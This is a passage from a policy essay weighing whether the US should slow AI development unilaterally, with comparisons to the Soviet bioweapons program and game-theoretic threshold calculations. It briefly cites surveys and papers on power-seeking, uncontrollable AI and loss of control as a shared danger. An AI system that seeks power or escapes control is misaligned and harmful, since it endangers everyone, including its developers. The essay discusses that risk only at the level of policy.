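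Recent restrictions offer a rougher test. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. But a nine-month gap would be within the range Epoch AI has already recorded. Washington also tightened the chip controls in November, so it would be hard to tell which restriction caused the change.

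Even strong evidence that China depends on American models would not necessarily favor a slowdown. American companies could cut off distillation by keeping their best models private while they continued to improve them at full speed. China would fall further behind, but the companies would gain no time to make the technology safer.

The Soviet program also relied on American weapons research and Western genetics. Nixon's decision cut off the supply of new weapons designs but did not slow Western genetics, which was more important for what Biopreparat wanted to do next. An AI slowdown could reduce both the dangerous systems and the research behind them, because largely the same companies produce both.

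However, once the basic methods were public, Biopreparat's scientists later used them to make resistant bacteria without an American weapon to copy. Chinese developers already know how to train large models, so they could probably keep improving them if American progress stopped, though more slowly. Their dependence on American progress makes restraint easier than it was in 1969, but restraint might delay them for only a limited time.

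### When developers endanger themselves

A biological weapons program could hurt the country that ran it, as the Sverdlovsk accident showed. Advanced AI might threaten its developer on a much larger scale, because a system that nobody could control would endanger the country that built it and everyone else.

Rendall and colleagues consider this the main difference from earlier arms races. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers thought power-seeking AI was at least as likely as not to emerge by 2043. Such surveys measure opinion, and respondents may have had different dangers in mind. But if the danger is real, even a government that cares only about its own survival has a reason to slow down. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) argues that the US and China obviously share this interest.

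Governments might not act on it. Rendall and colleagues think officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also quote a warning that officials in an AI race might accept a more than 10 percent risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind.

A more basic objection is that stopping may not make a country safer if its rival goes ahead. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the AI race with nuclear deterrence. Suppose a country is considering a nuclear first strike. *V* is the value of winning, *π* is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, *D* is the damage if it fails and the enemy retaliates, and *I* is the cost of trying. The country has no reason to strike unless the expected gain covers the expected loss:

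*πV* > (1 − *π*)*D* + *I*

Dividing by *π* gives the smallest prize that would justify the attack:

*V* > [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*] / *π*

If *D* = 100 and *I* = 10, a strike with a 50 percent chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than 120. With a 10 percent chance, the prize must be worth more than 1,000. A reliable ability to retaliate therefore makes waiting attractive, and both countries survive while they wait. In the paper's model of AI, however, the winner dominates completely and the loser cannot retaliate. A country that waits does not reduce the chance of a catastrophe, because the other country can still cause one.

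That conclusion depends on how the race ends. Suppose each country's AI has an independent 10 percent chance of causing a global disaster. If both countries build it, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent. If one stops, the chance falls to 10 percent. But if the first system to succeed ends the race, only one country builds it, and the risk is 10 percent whether or not the other stops. Stopping might increase the risk if the remaining developer were less careful.

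If a country's own AI could endanger it, restraint is easier to justify than it was in 1969, provided that stopping removes at least part of the danger. Nixon warned that biological weapons could have uncontrollable consequences, and that warning would apply more to an AI system that could copy itself than it did to American anthrax.

### Why "defection" is the wrong word

The Soviet Union broke a treaty it had signed, whereas no agreement forbids China from developing frontier AI. A Chinese company that carries on while American companies slow down is therefore not cheating. Game theorists call the uncooperative choice "defection" whether or not anyone has made a promise, but in a political argument the word suggests betrayal.

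China may not be trying to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues find that, at least in public, it is not obviously talking or acting as if it were. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people associated with the United States had created almost all of the narrative that China is racing. They also note that the US government has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which is odd if it is in an all-out race.

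China's public behavior does not rule out a secret AI project, since the Soviet Union publicly proposed a ban on biological weapons shortly before it expanded its own program. But a large AI program is more visible than Biopreparat was. If China is mostly trying to spread useful AI through its economy, American restraint might keep China from starting a race. Brundage and Werner warn that if Chinese leaders saw American AI as a threat to their rule, they could make a huge push and build giant data centers much faster than the United States.

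A country that competes openly is easier to plan for than one that secretly violates a treaty. But if the United States slowed AI alone, it could not accuse China of breaking a promise, and it would have none of the benefits that the BWC provided even while Moscow was violating it. Brundage thinks norms against biological weapons at least slowed their spread to smaller states and terrorists. A unilateral AI slowdown would not create such a norm by itself.

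### The formula applied to AI

The test from the discussion of American losses says that stopping alone pays if

*h* > (*d* − *s*) / (*g* + *d*)

where *h* is the chance that the rival follows, *d* is the loss from stopping alone, *s* is what stopping saves in any case, and *g* is the gain if both stop. For AI, suppose that *d* = 60 and *g* = 40.

If stopping forfeits revenue worth 15 and saves nothing, *s* is −15. The threshold is then 75/100, so the rival must be at least 75 percent likely to follow. If stopping also removes a danger worth 40, *s* rises to 25 and the threshold falls to 35 percent. Other beliefs give other answers:

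| Belief | *d* | *s* | *g* | How likely the rival must be to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping only loses revenue | 60 | −15 | 40 | 75% |
| Stopping also removes a danger worth 40 | 60 | 25 | 40 | 35% |
| The danger disappears only if both stop | 60 | −15 | 80 | 54% |
| Stopping removes the danger, and the rival's dependence halves the loss | 30 | 25 | 40 | 7% |
| Stopping removes the danger, but a lead is decisive | 200 | 25 | 40 | 73% |

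These illustrative numbers help to locate the disagreements. Dodge and Hochberg expect China to cheat and to profit from it, so for them *h* is close to zero and *d* is very large. Fearon's argument implies that defeat is less likely, which lowers *d*, as does Parrack's point about the American advantage in chips. *America First* also lowers *d*, because a rival that depends on American models gains less when the United States slows down. Rendall and colleagues put more weight on the danger of losing control, which raises *s* or *g* depending on whether one country can reduce that danger alone.

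Companies will calculate differently from governments because a company bears much of the lost revenue itself, while everyone shares the danger. Suppose a company counts only a tenth of the danger that stopping would remove. Then *s* is −15 + 4, or −11. With the other values unchanged, the company needs a 71 percent chance that its rivals will follow for stopping to be worthwhile, compared with 35 percent for a government that counts the whole danger.

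A milder slowdown requires less cooperation only if it shrinks *d* proportionally more than *g* and *s*, which is plausible when a short delay leaves most of the lead intact. If it halves all three, the threshold stays the same.

The terms also affect one another. Chinese leaders are more likely to slow down if they think their own systems threaten them. Convincing evidence that advanced AI is hard to control would raise *s* for the United States, and would also raise *h* if Beijing believed it.
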